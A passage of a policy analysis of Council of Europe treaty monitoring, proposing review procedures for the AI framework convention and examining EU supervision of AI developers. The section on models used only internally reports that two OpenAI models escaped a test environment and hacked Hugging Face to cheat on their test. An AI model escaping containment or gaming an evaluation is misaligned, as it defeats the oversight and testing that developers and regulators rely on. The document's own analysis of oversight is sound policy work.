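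The European Union offers a rough test of how much it matters who assesses implementation. The European Commission makes rule-of-law recommendations to member states each year. In its 2025 report, it judged that they had followed up 57% of the previous year's recommendations at least in part. Liberties (2026), a network of civil liberties groups, assessed the 2025 recommendations with the help of nearly 40 organisations. According to iGuRu's *Democracy on the radar*, 61% showed no visible progress, 13% had gone backwards and none was fully implemented. The two assessments cover different years, and campaigners have their own reasons to judge harshly. Still, the gap is wide enough to make it risky to measure any monitoring body's success by its own assessment of whether its advice was followed.

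### Bodies that do not publish a rate

ECRI's check on its priority recommendations gives very coarse results, since a state with two priorities can score only 0%, 50% or 100%. These scores are easy to understand but nearly useless for comparing countries. They do give campaigners one or two specific recommendations to track.

GRETA and GREVIO discuss earlier recommendations in their later reports but do not tally the results, so their influence is easier to examine one recommendation at a time. In 2019, for example, GREVIO asked France to base its definition of rape on the absence of consent. France did so in autumn 2025.

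The CPT publishes no implementation rate either, and one would be hard to calculate. A visit report can contain dozens of recommendations, from repairing a toilet to reducing the number of prisoners. They concern particular buildings, and the next delegation may visit different ones. A single percentage would also have hidden the CPT's finding in Azerbaijan in 2022 that prisons had improved while police custody had not changed.

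Independent statistics can help measure progress on some of the CPT's subjects. The Council of Europe collects prison figures every year through researchers at the University of Lausanne. On 31 January 2024, after more than 30 years of CPT visits, European prisons held 94.9 inmates for every 100 places, up from 93.5 a year earlier. These figures also have limits, since each government decides how many places its prisons have, and a war or an amnesty can reduce crowding by emptying prisons.

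### Whether monitoring caused the change

Crediting a reform to a monitoring body requires knowing what the government would have done without it. France adopted a new definition of rape after GREVIO's advice, but in between, 51 men were tried in Avignon, most of them accused of raping Gisèle Pelicot, whom her husband had drugged. The trial was constantly in the news for months in late 2024. Other European countries had also already changed their definitions. GREVIO may have helped by supplying a model and a treaty obligation, but it is hard to argue that its report was decisive.

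The CPT's influence is harder to isolate in Türkiye in the 1990s. The committee had long pressed the government to shorten police custody, because suspects are easiest to torture when they are cut off from judges and lawyers. It issued its second public statement on 6 December 1996. On 18 December the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in *Aksoy v. Turkey*, that the police had violated a man's rights by holding him for 14 days without bringing him before a judge. In March 1997 Türkiye cut the longest period of police custody in the provinces under emergency rule from 30 days to ten. Türkiye also wanted to join the European Union, which was watching its human rights record. The Court, the CPT and the EU were all asking for much the same thing, and no statistical method can separate their effects in a single country.

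The details of a reform sometimes suggest whether GRECO influenced it. Greece passed a law protecting whistleblowers in 2022 because an EU directive required it, and would have done so without GRECO. GRECO gave no credit for this law, since it covered only breaches of EU law in certain fields. In March 2024, Greece extended the protection to people who report bribery under national law, which was closer to what GRECO had recommended for the police. This extension is better evidence of GRECO's influence, though still not proof.

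Studies of many countries can compare states that had a particular safeguard with states that did not. The broadest work on torture is *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley. Working with researchers in 16 countries, they recorded which preventive measures existed in law, which the authorities applied in practice, and how common and severe torture was in each year from 1984 to 2014. They then tested which measures were associated with less torture.

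Police practices in the first hours of detention mattered most. Torture was less common where the police did not hold people in unofficial places, told families about an arrest, and let detainees see a lawyer and a doctor. Prosecuting torturers was the next most important factor. Monitoring places of detention was also associated with less torture, but more weakly. Complaints procedures had no measurable effect of their own. Practice differed widely from the law, and it was practice that affected how common torture was.

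These results are moderately encouraging for the CPT, because the safeguards that mattered most are among those it has recommended since its first years. A visiting body may therefore do more good by getting police stations to let lawyers in than by visiting the cells. But the study does not isolate the CPT's work, since its measure of monitoring covers national inspectors as well as the CPT. Two other weaknesses are that the Association for the Prevention of Torture commissioned the study and that sixteen countries is a small sample for separating the effects of measures that governments often introduce together.

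Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons studied the weakest form of supervision, in which a government reports on itself and a committee questions it about the report. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), they used data on states' reports to the UN Committee against Torture and found that taking part in the process was associated with less widespread torture. They attributed this to local organisations writing their own reports, domestic newspapers covering the hearing, and members of parliament asking questions.

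The finding goes against the common assumption that self-reporting is a formality, but it should be interpreted with caution. Governments that report on time may already be the ones trying to improve, and statistical controls can remove only part of that difference. Allegations of torture are also an inconsistent measure. They can rise when a country becomes freer, because victims and journalists begin to speak, and fall when a government frightens them into silence.

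Publicity does not always reduce abuses. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton examined what followed when the UN, Amnesty International and the Western press criticised governments in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. Criticised governments often improved political rights, for example by holding elections. Killings, torture and disappearances usually continued, and in some countries they increased. She suggested that some governments lack control over their forces, while others make visible concessions and use terror to offset them. A body that graded only laws would have recorded progress in countries where abuses continued.

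Together, the studies suggest that monitoring probably reduces abuse somewhat, mostly where other conditions favour it. No study yet separates the effect of one Council of Europe body from everything else acting on the same governments. The evidence for GRECO is weaker because nobody has a reliable yearly measure of corruption to compare with its detailed record of reforms.

### Why governments comply

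Scholars of international law have offered several explanations of why states carry out commitments that nobody can enforce, and each explanation implies a different kind of monitoring body.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most governments intend to keep their promises. When governments fail, they argued, it is usually because the rules are unclear, money or skilled staff are lacking, or reforms take time. They recommended dialogue and technical help, and thought sanctions did little good. Much of GRECO's record fits this view. Greece had completed none of its recommendations after two years and a third of them after four, and Finland did most of its work near the end.

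But a lack of capacity cannot explain the pattern within a single country. Belgium is wealthy, and its parliament and courts have the same access to legal drafters, yet it implemented the recommendations on judges and not those on members of parliament. Moldova is much poorer but shows the same kind of split. According to Radio Moldova's figures, it has fully implemented seven of 25 fifth-round recommendations, including only one of the 13 on top officials, which leaves six of the 12 on the police. In both countries, the difference lies in who would have to follow the new rules.

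This pattern fits the argument that George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They held that high compliance often means an agreement asks for little more than governments would have done anyway. They also held that when an agreement demands a real sacrifice, states need to fear the consequences of breaking it. On this view, GRECO gets governments to adopt codes of conduct because the codes demand little of ministers, and it struggles to get bans on lucrative jobs after office because it cannot impose penalties. The quicker response to the financial blacklists described in the previous section also fits their argument.

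Candidates for EU membership should have a strong incentive to carry out GRECO's recommendations, because the EU uses GRECO's findings when it assesses them, but their records are uneven. North Macedonia has carried out most of its recommendations and Serbia very few, while Montenegro had completed three of 22 by 2024. The three cases began at different times, which accounts for some of the gap. The incentive may also weaken when accession seems far off, or when leaders value their hold on the police and prosecutors more than membership.

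Beth Simmons argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties help mainly through domestic politics, by giving local people an item on the parliamentary agenda, an argument in court or a cause to organise around. She expected the largest effects in countries between stable democracy and dictatorship, because citizens of stable democracies already have most of the rights in question and citizens of dictatorships cannot safely demand them.

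Switzerland is an example from GRECO's own field, although it is one of the stable democracies in which Simmons expected less effect. GRECO criticised the country in 2011 for having no federal rules on party funding, and the federal government at first declined to legislate. In 2017 campaigners submitted a popular initiative with more than 100,000 signatures, and parliament responded with a disclosure law in 2021. Voters in the cantons of Schwyz and Fribourg approved rules of their own in 2018. The number of cantons with such rules rose from two in 2011 to seven by 2024, although GRECO had addressed its recommendations to the federal level. GRECO counts this as evidence of its influence. The campaigners pressed for the changes and could cite GRECO's criticism, and it is hard to say how far they would have got without it.

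In Serbia, by contrast, a competent local organisation examined the recommendations closely and published its results, but the government took no action on nearly half of them. Campaigners can use information to put pressure on a government only if voters, judges or members of parliament are able and willing to act on it. Unlike their Serbian counterparts, Swiss campaigners could force a national vote.

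The evidence suggests that the best predictor of whether a government will carry out a recommendation is how much officeholders would lose by it. Domestic pressure is the most plausible reason why reluctant politicians sometimes accept recommendations that disadvantage them. Dialogue seems to help most with governments that have already decided to act, as in Greece, where officials used the time between two reports to write codes of conduct that GRECO had described in some detail.

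## Monitoring states under the AI convention

Governments act most slowly on recommendations that go against the interests of their own officeholders. A monitor of the AI convention would often have to make such recommendations, because it would examine how ministries, police forces and border agencies themselves use AI. The Conference of the Parties cannot penalise governments for delay, but it can write rules of procedure under which outsiders examine every party at regular intervals and publish their findings. It must adopt its rules by consensus within twelve months, so governments that want regular examination should have a draft ready before the convention enters into force.

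### How the drafters left the procedure open

The Council of Europe's first committee on AI, CAHAI, recommended "appropriate follow-up mechanisms" in its feasibility study of December 2020 but thought it too early to choose among them. It listed the kinds of body that other Council treaties use, such as independent expert groups, consultative committees and committees of the parties, and also suggested an observatory to track how AI affects society.

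Governments were already divided at the session that adopted the study. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021), Russia, then still a member, wanted each state to define its own oversight and suggested a committee of the parties to collect and circulate good practice. The Netherlands, Sweden, Canada and Israel did not want the study to recommend one type of instrument over another.

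A smaller working group discussed compliance on 31 May and 1 June 2021, using proposals that a Russian and a British participant had coordinated. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) records that some delegations called the proposals premature, burdensome and costly, and preferred to share good and bad practices. Their objections concerned supervisory authorities and do not prove that they opposed an international monitoring body, but they suggest that these delegations would resist any rule that requires new staff. The group agreed that whoever supervises AI in the public sector should be independent of that sector. Article 26 of the final convention is looser and lets a government place the supervisor inside one of its own departments.

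*Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2022), CAHAI's final paper of December 2021, has two sentences on the international body. They call for a "committee of the parties" and refer to the standard clauses of other Council treaties. The paper's later chapters, on impact assessment and the public sector, are more useful to a monitor. CAHAI proposed a short initial review of every AI system to decide whether it needs a full assessment, independent audits with published results, and public registers of the systems that authorities use. The convention does not require such registers, but the Conference could still ask for the same information.

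*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly, explains that negotiators accepted the reporting duty late, as part of a bargain that also lets each party choose how to treat private companies. They reached the compromise on companies in a drafting group open only to potential parties. They also added the twelve-month deadline for the rules at a very advanced stage. Ævarsdóttir would have preferred an express power to monitor, but she considers the Conference's powers to identify problems in implementation and make specific recommendations a sufficient legal basis for reviewing each party.

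The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's opinion *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) invited the Conference of the Parties to "conduct a proper review" of how all parties deal with private actors. The Assembly also proposed investigative powers for national oversight bodies and a role for national parliaments in the follow-up. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention a month later without either addition. A government that opposes individual reviews can therefore argue that the drafters could have written a monitoring clause and chose not to. The best reply is that committees under older Council treaties developed reviews from equally modest wording.

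### Three treaties that began with less

The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities does not mention country visits. Under Articles 24 to 26, each party sends information on its laws and other measures within a year of joining and periodically after that. The Committee of Ministers evaluates this information with the help of an advisory committee of experts. The Committee of Ministers set out the procedure in Resolution (97) 10 in September 1997, a few months before the treaty entered into force. Under the resolution, the experts could meet representatives of the government under review, but needed a specific mandate to meet anyone else.

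Visits began by invitation, first from Finland in 1999, while the experts were examining its first report, and then from other governments. The Committee of Ministers later gave the experts a general mandate to meet non-governmental sources during visits, so that they no longer had to ask each time. Visits became a normal part of the review before any treaty text or general rule required them. In December 2019, resolution CM/Res(2019)49 replaced the 1997 resolution and made visits a regular step.

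The Committee of Ministers adjusted other rules in the same way, as problems appeared. Some governments sent their reports years late, so the Committee let the experts start a review without a report. It first tied publication of the experts' opinion to its own decision on the state, which could take a long time. It later changed the rule so that the opinion is published after four months unless the state objects.

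This precedent supports starting with written reports and voluntary visits, but two differences make it less reassuring. The minorities convention provides for a committee of experts, which could press for visits. The AI convention does not, so the Conference must first create one. Many of the early parties to the minorities convention also wanted to join the European Union, which made minority protection a condition of membership. Canada or Japan would have no comparable reason to invite a delegation.

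The 2001 cybercrime convention is closer in wording to the AI convention. Under Article 46, the parties consult periodically on how to use and implement the treaty, including any problems and the effects of declarations made under it. Article 23 of the AI convention contains almost the same phrase. The cybercrime committee, T-CY, needed no further authority to start assessing the parties. It takes a few articles at a time, sends every party a questionnaire and adopts one report with findings on each country. The first report, in December 2012, covered how quickly authorities can preserve computer data for an investigation. The second, two years later, covered mutual legal assistance.

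The United States is a party to the cybercrime convention and took part in these assessments. Its participation is the best available argument that non-European governments could accept written reviews under the AI convention. But police forces gain directly when other countries preserve evidence for them, and no government gains as directly when another explains its welfare software to the people the software affects.

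The data protection convention of 1981, Convention 108, also began with a committee that gave opinions and did not review the parties. A 2018 protocol sets out a modernised version, known as 108+, with the powers that the AI convention lacks. Each party undertakes to let the committee evaluate its measures and to contribute actively to the evaluation. The committee can recommend steps to a party that does not comply, and it assesses candidates' data protection before they join. These powers required a new treaty, which needs 38 ratifications to enter into force and was still short of them seven years after it opened for signature. The Conference could wait a decade for an equally explicit mandate on AI.

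Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director whom Ævarsdóttir quoted, credited the data protection and cybercrime committees with turning their conventions into effective global benchmarks. He was responsible for this field at the Council, so he is not a neutral source. Many countries have copied the two treaties, but that is different from getting the existing parties to comply.

### The limit on what the rules can require

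Article 24 lets the Conference decide the format and process of reports, so it can impose a questionnaire, set deadlines and question a government about its answers. The convention does not oblige a party to admit visitors or open its files, and the Conference cannot create such a duty through its rules of procedure. A visit needs the party's consent, unless the party has accepted visits in a separate protocol.

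An ordinary amendment is a poor way to add such a duty. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters intended amendments for minor procedural and technical changes. An amendment also takes effect only after the Committee of Ministers has approved it and every party has accepted it. An optional protocol would bind only the states that ratify it, so willing governments could go ahead without the others. The United Nations used this method in 2002, when it added a system of prison visits to its 1984 convention against torture.

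Within that limit, the Conference has seven main choices to make:

| Choice | Basis in the AI convention | Rule that Council practice favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Article 23(6), on engaging expertise | Independent experts write the report, and the Conference adds recommendations |
| What parties report | Article 24 | Answers to a common questionnaire, with documents |
| Whether there are visits | No duty, so the party must consent | A visit in every review, under a standing invitation |
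| Whether recommendations name a country | Article 23(2)(a) and (c) | Recommendations addressed to one party |
| What the Conference publishes | Article 24, on the reporting process | Everything by a fixed date, except protected details |
| How it grades progress | Article 24, on periodic reports | Grades for a few priority recommendations |
| What happens to a party that does nothing | Articles 23(2) and 24 | A review without the party's help, and a public record |

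### Who examines, and what parties report

The Conference should copy the arrangement at GRETA and GREVIO, in which experts elected by the parties write the report and governments press for action on it. GREVIO started with ten members and was to grow to 15 as more states ratified, and an AI panel could start smaller. It would need human rights lawyers, engineers who have audited AI systems, and people who have bought or run such systems for a public authority.

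Canada, Japan and the United States may object that Article 23(6) only lets the Conference of the Parties propose a monitoring panel to the Committee of Ministers, where they have no vote. The Conference can meet much of this objection by proposing that the parties elect the panel. The Committee of Ministers would then approve the system without choosing its members. Cost is another obstacle, since the Council's ordinary budget covers only its member states' share and every other party, including the EU, has to contribute separately. If the Committee of Ministers rejects the proposal, parties could lend experts to the Conference as rapporteurs, as members do in GRECO.

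Without a common questionnaire, each government will describe its best laws and leave out the rest. The questionnaire should cover at least:

- the public authorities that use AI to decide about individuals, starting with one sector per round, such as policing or social benefits;
- for each system, the details that CAHAI wanted in public registers: its purpose, who built it and who runs it, basic facts about the model, how well it performs and the result of any impact assessment;
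- the number of complaints people made, and how many led to a changed decision or another remedy;
- the measures the party chose for private actors, with the number of inspections and penalties;
- the staff, budget and legal powers of the national oversight body.

Governments that found supervision burdensome in 2021 will say the same about this list. The Conference can reduce the work by accepting documents that a party has already prepared for another body. It should still ask for figures on complaints and inspections, because they show whether anyone uses the laws. Choosing one sector per round also keeps the task manageable, but years pass before the last state answers, as GRECO has found with its themes.

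The convention excludes national security activities, so parties do not have to report on them. A party could shorten its list by classing ordinary police systems as security systems. The Conference should therefore ask each party how it draws the line, without asking it to identify the systems it excludes. A federal state may also enter a reservation, the only kind the convention permits, because its national government cannot always bind its regions. If it does, its report should explain who supervises AI in those regions.

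Four years would be a reasonable interval between full reports. The five-year interval under the minorities convention is long for a technology that authorities may replace several times in that period. The drafters also encouraged the parties to invite signatories to share information, so the Conference could send the questionnaire to the United States, Canada and Japan before they ratify. These states could decline, but a first answer would take little effort and would show the Conference which questions work.

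### Visits by invitation

The Conference should invite each party to declare in its first report that it will receive a delegation in every review. A government may prefer to agree once, when nobody is criticising it, rather than decide during a dispute. The declaration would be a political promise that a later government can withdraw.

A delegation of three or four experts could learn a good deal in a week. Suppose a city uses software to select benefit claims for investigation, and the ministry reports that a human being takes every decision. The experts could ask caseworkers how long they spend on each file and how often they overrule the software, then compare the answers with the logs. They could also ask people who lost benefits whether anyone told them that software had selected their claim. The government's written answers are unlikely to include any of this information.

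A visit by invitation is of little use if the host government controls everything, so the rules should set standard terms that a government accepts when it invites a delegation. The terms should let the experts choose at least half of the places they visit, see the documents and logs of the systems they examine, and speak to staff and affected people in private. They should also forbid reprisals against anyone who talks to the experts, which the CPT's treaty does not expressly do.

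Some of the governments with most to hide will refuse visits, and the Conference cannot compel them to accept. It can require written reasons from any party that refuses, and it can have the experts record in their report that they saw nothing first-hand. The experts could then question officials in Strasbourg and rely more on journalists, auditors and local organisations. Article 23(2)(f) also allows the Conference to hold public hearings. States content with the voluntary system could later negotiate a protocol that allows visits without fresh consent.

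### Recommendations that name a country

All seven Council monitoring bodies address recommendations to individual states. A general recommendation that "parties should improve transparency" lets each government assume it concerns the others. Opponents can argue that Article 23(2)(c) covers only questions of interpretation and application, so the Conference may address only all parties together. Ævarsdóttir's reading, that the Conference may also address individual states, is more persuasive because the Conference can hardly identify problems in implementation without saying where they are. Under the explanatory report, parties should also take these non-binding recommendations into account in good faith. If some governments still resist, a report modelled on the T-CY's, covering one topic with findings on each country, would be an acceptable first step.

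Voting will probably cause more trouble. The EU intends to ask for 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). (This Council consists of ministers from EU governments and is separate from the Council of Europe.) If there were five parties including the EU, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes. If all the signatories joined, it would still hold more than half. Under a simple majority, it could pass or defeat any recommendation by itself, including one about the EU.

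Two rules would limit the problem. A party under review should not vote on the recommendations addressed to it, as in GRECO's "consensus minus one". Other decisions should require a majority of the parties as well as a majority of the votes. The EU may resist, but it has a fallback. If it does not get 27 votes, the Commission is to propose that member states join the convention alongside it. The rules need consensus, so either side can delay them, and this dispute could take up much of the twelve months.

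### Publication and grades

The Conference should publish each party's report when it arrives, as the Council does under the minorities convention. It should publish the experts' report on a fixed date, with the party's comments attached. GRECO's experience shows that a government's veto over publication is hard to remove once the rules contain one. A deadline is easiest to adopt at the beginning, before any government has a bad report to hide.

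Police forces and companies may object that they will tell the experts less if everything becomes public. That is a good reason to put trade secrets, security weaknesses and personal data in a confidential annex, but it does not justify keeping the whole report secret. The CPT accepted confidentiality in return for the right to enter any cell at any time, and the Conference would receive no such right.

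ECRI's method is the best starting point for measuring progress. The experts should mark three to five recommendations as priorities and check only those between full reviews. Each priority should have a test that outsiders can apply, such as "the police publish a list of the AI systems they use, with the purpose of each, by 31 December 2031". The experts could then grade law and practice separately. A party that has passed a law on registers but listed few systems would receive a good grade for law and a poor one for practice, whereas GRECO would probably record only "partly implemented".

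Governments will object, correctly, that grades invite rankings. The Conference can discourage rankings by not publishing an overall percentage. A more serious objection is that the convention's duties are so broad that the experts will sometimes have no clear standard to grade against. In those cases, they should leave the recommendation ungraded and describe what they found.

### A party that does nothing

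The convention provides no penalty for a party that ignores its reporting duty, but the rules can at least make its silence visible and prevent it from stopping the review. A workable sequence would be:

1. On the day after a deadline, the secretariat publishes the name of the party and the number of days its report is late. Nobody votes on this.
2. After six months, the Secretary General writes to the foreign minister.
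3. After twelve months, the experts start the review without a report, using public sources and information from the national oversight body and local organisations.
4. If the party still does not answer, the Conference holds a public hearing on the experts' findings and adopts recommendations in its absence.

The first three steps should be automatic, because a government's allies can otherwise delay them. But a determined government could still go through all four without complying. Article 29 offers other parties little help, since it requires only that parties seek to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The sequence would work best on governments that are disorganised or short of staff, and on those whose parliaments and newspapers take an interest.

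### National bodies and the work between visits

A panel that sees each country once in four years would miss most of what happens. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring every party to have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance. The model is the UN's optional protocol on torture prevention, which requires each party to designate a national preventive mechanism, an independent body that can enter places of detention, see records and interview detainees in private. The authorities must consider the mechanism's recommendations, and the state must publish the mechanism's annual reports. The protocol also forbids reprisals against people who give the mechanism information.

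National bodies can carry out far more inspections than an international one. France's mechanism, the Contrôleur général des lieux de privation de liberté, visits well over 100 places in a typical year, more than half as many as the CPT visited across all its countries in 2025. The two kinds of body also help each other. National inspectors know the system and can return the next month, while the CPT can publicly make criticisms that national inspectors may find awkward to make of their own government.

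An Article 26 body could play the same part for AI. Between international reviews it would:

- receive complaints and record what happened to each;
- examine a sample of systems every year, including their logs;
- check the priority recommendations, so that the experts do not depend on the government's own account;
- send its findings directly to the panel, without asking a ministry first.

Most governments would give these tasks to a data protection authority, an equality body or a market regulator, and many would divide them among several. The convention requires these bodies to co-operate but does not specify which one represents them, so each party should name one contact. The Parliamentary Assembly proposed investigative powers, which would have helped. The convention instead requires only that the body have "necessary powers", and a government could decide that a small office that answers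 letters is enough. The panel should therefore examine the body itself in the first review and ask when it last obtained documents from an unwilling authority.

The torture-prevention model is also weaker in this field because software inspectors need the operator's records and someone who can interpret them, whereas a doctor visiting a cell can see an injury directly. Few oversight bodies have staff with these skills, and they compete for them with companies that pay better. A shared pool of technical staff at the Council of Europe, lent to national bodies for particular cases, might be a better use of money than a larger international panel.

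### Why this is not arms-control inspection

Some proposals for international AI agreements would limit how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. The Council of Europe's kind of monitoring could not verify such a limit, because its experts judge whether laws, institutions and everyday practice meet a broad standard. Verifying it would be more like arms control, where inspectors try to establish a quantity before a violator can benefit from cheating.

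The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its methods show what verification takes. Each state declares its material, and inspectors weigh and measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. For plutonium ready for use in a bomb, it aims to detect a diversion within about a month. The chemical weapons convention goes further on access. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another party, and the treaty's executive council can stop it only with a three-quarters majority. No party has ever made such a demand, which suggests that governments find even a strong right hard to use against one another.

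A limit on training would require comparable evidence of how many computer chips exist, where they are and what they have been calculating. Inspectors cannot tell what chips are being used for by looking at them, because the same racks can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are working on, that developers keep records of each training run, and that inspectors compare the two on a sample of chips. Authorities would also track chip sales so that nobody could train on chips unknown to inspectors.

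The AI convention does not provide for inspecting training runs. It sets no limit on training, leaves out defence, and largely excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. Visits every four years would also come too late, since a training run can be over in a few months. The panel could take the more modest step of checking whether a state has an authority that collects information about large training runs and acts on it, much as MONEYVAL examines bank supervisors. Arms inspectors who counted a country's chips would not learn whether people assessed by AI systems there can appeal.

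### A first review of the European Union

The EU was the first to ratify, so it will be among the first parties that have to report. Assuming again that the convention enters into force on 1 May 2027, a review under the rules proposed here could run as follows:

| Date | Months after entry into force | Step | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | 0 | The EU becomes a party | Convention |
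| By 1 May 2028 | 12 | The Conference adopts its rules and questionnaire, and proposes an expert panel | Convention, for the rules |
| By the end of 2028 | 20 | The parties elect the experts | Proposed |
| By 1 May 2029 | 24 | The EU reports, and the secretariat publishes the report | Convention, for the report |
| October 2029 | 29 | A delegation visits Brussels and two member states | Proposed, with consent |
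| January 2030 | 32 | The EU receives the draft and has two months to comment | Proposed |
| April 2030 | 35 | The experts adopt and publish their report | Proposed |
| June 2030 | 37 | The Conference adopts recommendations, without the EU's votes | Proposed |
| December 2031 | 55 | The EU reports on the priority recommendations | Proposed |
| April 2032 | 59 | The experts publish grades | Proposed |
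| 1 May 2033 | 72 | Second full report | Proposed |

Even on this fairly fast schedule, the first findings would appear almost three years after entry into force. The Conference could save several months by electing the experts as soon as it has adopted the rules, but it cannot require the EU to report early.

The first difficulty would be establishing who has to answer. The EU decided that it alone should become a party and that it would implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. The European Commission represents it in the Conference, and one official from each member state is invited to accompany the delegation. But the police forces and benefit offices that use AI mostly belong to the member states, which are not parties. If the Commission replied that a police practice was a national matter, and the member state replied that it had no obligations under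 the convention, nobody would have to explain the practice. The questionnaire should therefore ask the Commission to name the authority responsible for each system in the sample.

The visit would raise the same problem. The Commission can admit experts to its own offices, but not to a police headquarters in Lisbon or Warsaw. The experts would also need consent from the governments of the two countries they visit, which should have different ways of organising oversight. The Commission also has to involve the member states in any position it takes, so it may need at least two months to comment on the draft.

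The experts could start their substantive review with the EU's declaration on private actors. They could compare the convention with the AI Act, then ask each member state for enforcement figures. A country with no complaints or inspections by 2029 deserves a closer look than one with many cases.

The EU's border and police databases would be a good public-sector subject for monitoring. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act gave AI components already in these databases until the end of 2030 to comply. The convention gives public authorities no such delay. The experts would arrive in 2029, and the EU would have to show them which other rules already protect a traveller whose application an AI system flags. A suitable priority recommendation would be for the EU to publish, by a fixed date, a list of the AI components in these databases with an impact assessment for each.

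The experts could examine almost nothing about national security, because the decision requires the Commission to refrain from discussing or taking a position on national security activities in the Conference. They could still ask how the EU distinguishes these activities from ordinary policing. A person who believes a security service has misused AI would have to go to the national courts and then to the European Court of Human Rights, which has jurisdiction over all 27 member states.

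Experts from EU countries should not examine the EU, just as CPT members do not visit their own states. With only four other parties, that could leave very few people to choose from, some of them from countries such as Norway that adopt much EU law. The Conference could recruit experts for the first review from signatories such as Canada and Japan, whose governments have not yet agreed to be reviewed themselves.

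## Monitoring AI developers

The rules proposed in the previous section would show how governments use and regulate AI, but much less about the companies that build the strongest models. A delegation visiting a ministry learns only what the ministry knows, which may be very little. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another firm's systems.

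### Reaching a company through its government

Only states and the EU can join the Council of Europe's AI convention, so companies have no duties under it. OpenAI, for example, could lawfully refuse to admit a Council of Europe delegation to its San Francisco offices. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) has the same difficulty with private care homes. Inspectors can enter an AI company only if national law allows it, and that law would also have to allow international experts to join them.

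The EU has gone furthest towards this by declaring that it will apply the convention to private actors through the AI Act. The declaration, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces, adds that other EU laws may contribute. The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. American developers that do so therefore come under European supervision, although the United States has not ratified the convention.

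A Council of Europe panel could not supervise these companies itself, but it could examine how the European Commission supervises them. It could ask the Commission how many models it has tested, which incidents it knows about and what it has made companies change. MONEYVAL does this with bank supervisors, and also meets some of the banks to check whether the supervisors' accounts are accurate.

The Commission could also appoint a member of the panel as one of the independent experts who evaluate models on its behalf. That person would work for the Commission under its confidentiality rules and could not report to Strasbourg, so the appointment would help the Commission more than the panel.

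### Models that a company uses only internally

Like the convention, the AI Act has an exclusion for research. It covers research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this exclusion.

The rules for a model that only a company's own staff use depend largely on where they use it. Under the Act, a company puts an AI system into service if it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, so an internal tool might count in a Dublin office but would not in San Francisco. The duties on general-purpose models begin only when a company places the model on the market. A recital confirms that these duties should not apply to purely internal use if no product for others depends on the model and nobody's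 rights are affected. This gap matters because a developer's strongest model is often one it has not released.

The exclusion came into dispute in 2026. In July two OpenAI models, including the flagship Sol, escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test they were taking (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the EU AI Act does not cover testing and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model has escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported both views and said the Commission compared the case to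 a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading is better for a model that no customer can use yet, because an escape does not count as supplying the model. The Commission has a stronger case if the company already sells the model in the EU, because the exclusion ends once the model is on sale. The dispute may therefore depend on which version escaped and when it went on sale.

The convention's exclusion for research is narrower than the AI Act's. It does not apply if the testing could interfere with human rights, which could happen if an agent being tested gets into health files. The AI Act has no such exception beyond trials in real-world conditions, meaning planned tests outside a laboratory. The EU has promised to apply the convention through the AI Act, so its first review should establish which other EU law covers the research that only the AI Act excludes.

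### What exists in late 2026

Several schemes already examine developers, but none combines legal access, a published report and a later check:

| Scheme | Basis | Access | Publication | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Law | Documents, and models on the EU market | No duty to publish a report on each company | Binding orders, recall, fines |
| British and American testing institutes | Mostly agreements with developers | Models before and after release | Results the institutes choose to release | Developers fix flaws if they agree |
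| Hiroshima process reporting | Voluntary | None beyond a questionnaire | The developers' answers | New answers in later rounds |
| Independent reviewers | Invitation from the developer | What the developer shows them | Often a summary | Usually none |
| AI Safety Index | None needed | Public material and a questionnaire | Grades, with reasons | Grades in the next edition |

**The EU AI Office**, part of the Commission, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market. Christoph (2026) described these as steps of increasing severity in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that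 a company can be fined just for giving a misleading answer or refusing access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to everything that an AI company's own employees can see, including source code, the machines that run the model, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Commission may also tell the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

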